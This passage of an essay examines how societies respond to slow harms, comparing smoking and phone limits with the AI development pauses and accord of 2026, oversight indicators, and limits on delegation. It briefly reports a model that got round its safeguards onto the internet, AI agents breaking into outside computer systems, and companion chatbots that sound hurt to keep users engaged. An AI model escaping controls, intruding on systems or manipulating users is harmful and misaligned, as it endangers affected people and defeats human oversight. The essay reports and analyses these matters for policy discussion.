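Smoking is a closer comparison, because nicotine affects what people want. Researchers linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. Smoking among American adults then took more than half a century to fall to its present low level. Still, most smokers kept their own judgement despite the craving. In a 2015 survey, 68% said they wanted to stop. Most adults also did not smoke, even in the 1960s, so they could support restrictions without giving anything up.

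These reversals show that societies can correct a slow harm even when a rich industry resists. But they had advantages that a reversal of value drift might lack. Nearly everyone agrees that cancer and brain damage are bad, whereas people whose values have drifted may like the result. Refiners had other ways to make engines run smoothly without lead. And governments did not need cigarettes or leaded petrol to govern, so they could still act after a delay of 48 years. If AI systems ran the ministries and the police, governments might lose the power to act during a delay that long.

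### Limits on children's phones and social media

Governments have responded to smartphones sooner. In 2018 France banned them in schools for most pupils under about 15, and UNESCO counted 79 education systems with some kind of ban by the end of 2024. In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law requiring social media companies to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, about fifteen years after Instagram launched. Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for similar limits in 2025.

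Within weeks, the Australian government said that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so the figure does not measure how many children stopped using social media. Some children had several accounts, and a child can open a new one by giving a false age.

Researchers have studied school phone bans more, and have found modest effects. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools. Pupils at schools that restricted phones used them about 40 minutes less during the school day, but their total use was no lower and their mental well-being was no better. In a large Florida school district, David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban and test scores were slightly higher in the second.

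An experiment with American college students suggests that coordination can be a bigger obstacle to changing course than motivation. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students would need an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it, but would pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. Many of them used the app every day even though they would have preferred that nobody had it. This counts against the idea that people who adopt a technology soon lose the ability to object to it, and it gives governments a reason to set limits that individuals would not keep alone.

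Limits on children's use also avoid much of the reflexivity problem, because adults set them and most of today's legislators grew up without smartphones. They can compare childhood with and without smartphones, as Patterson compared two kinds of air, but in forty years few legislators will be able to. Groups such as the Amish would still offer a comparison, though their way of life is very different in other respects too.

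### The AI pauses of 2026

AI companies changed course much faster in 2026. In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" was published, with "the frontier" meaning the most capable AI models. By August, Siegler (2026) compared the leading companies to racing drivers slowing down behind a safety car, though no formal agreement required them to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round its safeguards and onto the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The same month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that work on preventing harm needs time to catch up with what AI can do.

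On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the auditors' reports. But the accord is voluntary, and Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

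Follow-up on the AI accord has been slow. A new government task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines for the companies to hire their auditors (the end of December) and have minimum internal standards (the end of January 2027), according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

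Anthropic had meanwhile delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

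Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company released two new models on 9 November. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company told investors about the delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

These events partly support Davidson. A few rivals did hold back, and both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that this put a company at a competitive disadvantage. But each company decided for itself how long to wait. A joint decision might be illegal. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the same article, explains that the authorities could treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

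Six weeks may also be far too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) adds that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing itself, even if it also encourages them to be more careful.

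All this is weak evidence about whether people would notice slow changes in values and respond to them. OpenAI's pause followed a security failure. Agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into outside computer systems, which strengthened the calls for a slowdown. No incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but even that was meant to protect its model from theft and improve its alignment. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems. An auditor could find all these controls in order without learning whether users had become lonelier or worse at judging things for themselves.

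On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that as AI advances, people must stay free to act for themselves and humanity must keep charge of where it is heading. The two also suggested limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but a companion app could stay well within that limit and still change what its users want.

### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose statistics that would reveal a loss of human influence even if people did not feel it. Governments could record how much of national income AI produces, separately from labour and capital. They could also track what fraction of major business decisions are made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. The complexity of new laws would also be informative, because people cannot easily influence laws they do not understand.

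Sahoo proposes that if any part of his index of human influence on culture drops by more than a set amount within a year, regulators should have to investigate, and companies should have to prove that their systems did not cause the drop.

A gradual decline could escape this rule. Suppose the limit is five percentage points a year, and the share of people's attention going to human-made works falls by four. It would drop from 90% to 50% in ten years without triggering an investigation. Sahoo also proposes warning thresholds, which would catch the decline unless officials lowered them as they got used to smaller figures. Doctors made much the same mistake with lead when they took common levels for natural ones. A fixed record of how people live now would help prevent this mistake.

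Parts of this already exist. Economists have measured labour's share of income for decades, and Sharma and colleagues searched one company's conversations for signs of disempowerment. Sahoo's index is only a proposal. In August 2025, Duvenaud mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He also mentioned an attempt to improve forecasting, in which researchers would train language models only on texts written before, say, 1950 and test how well the models predicted later events. If a method did well, people might be able to use it to foresee a harm before it was large enough to measure. Duvenaud said the research was at an early stage.

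### Limits on delegation

Laws could also require people to oversee critical decisions, or forbid AI systems to own property. This would directly protect the power people still had, however much their values had changed. But Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs, the stronger the reason to evade it. If only some countries adopted them, the countries where people had the least influence could end up with the strongest economies.

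Since 2018, European Union data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to have software alone make decisions that seriously affect them. A firm can meet such a requirement by paying someone to approve what the software recommends. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking that the policies require. They may keep the formal power to reject the software's recommendations but hardly ever use it.

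As a trial limit on its own research, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If such a model appeared every four months, the 14-day wait would cover about 12% of the time, and the proposed legal wait would cover between half and three quarters. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

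Some people in the industry doubt that any such limit can last. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi describes a dispute about "handoverism", the plan to let AI systems take charge. thezvi opposes the plan but thinks the alternatives are unstable or worse, unless companies refrain from building superintelligent AI at all. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, makes a more modest request: that the government obtain reports on how much of AI development companies have already automated. Such reports would show whether people were still making the decisions, though they would not prevent anything by themselves.

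### AI that represents individuals

Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI system that actively represents their political interests. Such a delegate could read a thousand-page bill, find the clause that cuts its user's pension and look for allies among millions of other delegates. This would help people detect problems and coordinate faster than they could alone. Kulveit and colleagues also include delegates among their remedies.

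An AI delegate has to know what its user wants, but systems that learn people's preferences can change those preferences or hold people to wishes they have outgrown. Delegates may also be too weak to protect their users' interests. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AI capable of organising an effective protest, and expects states to keep the best models for themselves. A citizen's delegate could then explain exactly what she was losing but not help her keep it.

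Nobody has tried this on a large scale. The nearest experiment may be the one in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, which involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. An AI system read each group member's opinion on a political question, predicted how that person would rate various joint statements, and offered the ones most likely to win support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But the participants gave their own opinions and chose between the statements themselves, so the system was closer to a mediator than a representative.

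### Design that protects users' judgement

People can notice and object to a harmful change only if they can still think about it for themselves. Some AI designs help people keep doing so. In the Turkish trial, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm to students' learning. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested other designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such as making people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs led participants to follow bad advice less often, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to leave such protections out.

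Laws could remove that disadvantage by applying to every company at once. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to show a reminder at least every three hours to any user they know is a child. The reminder must tell the child to take a break and that they are not talking to a person. Sahoo would also ban designs that exploit people's need for company to keep them using a product.

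Reminding the woman that her companion was an AI would have made little difference, because she always knew. A rule against training the companion to sound hurt when she made plans might have made more of a difference, and an inspector could enforce that rule even if she had no complaint.
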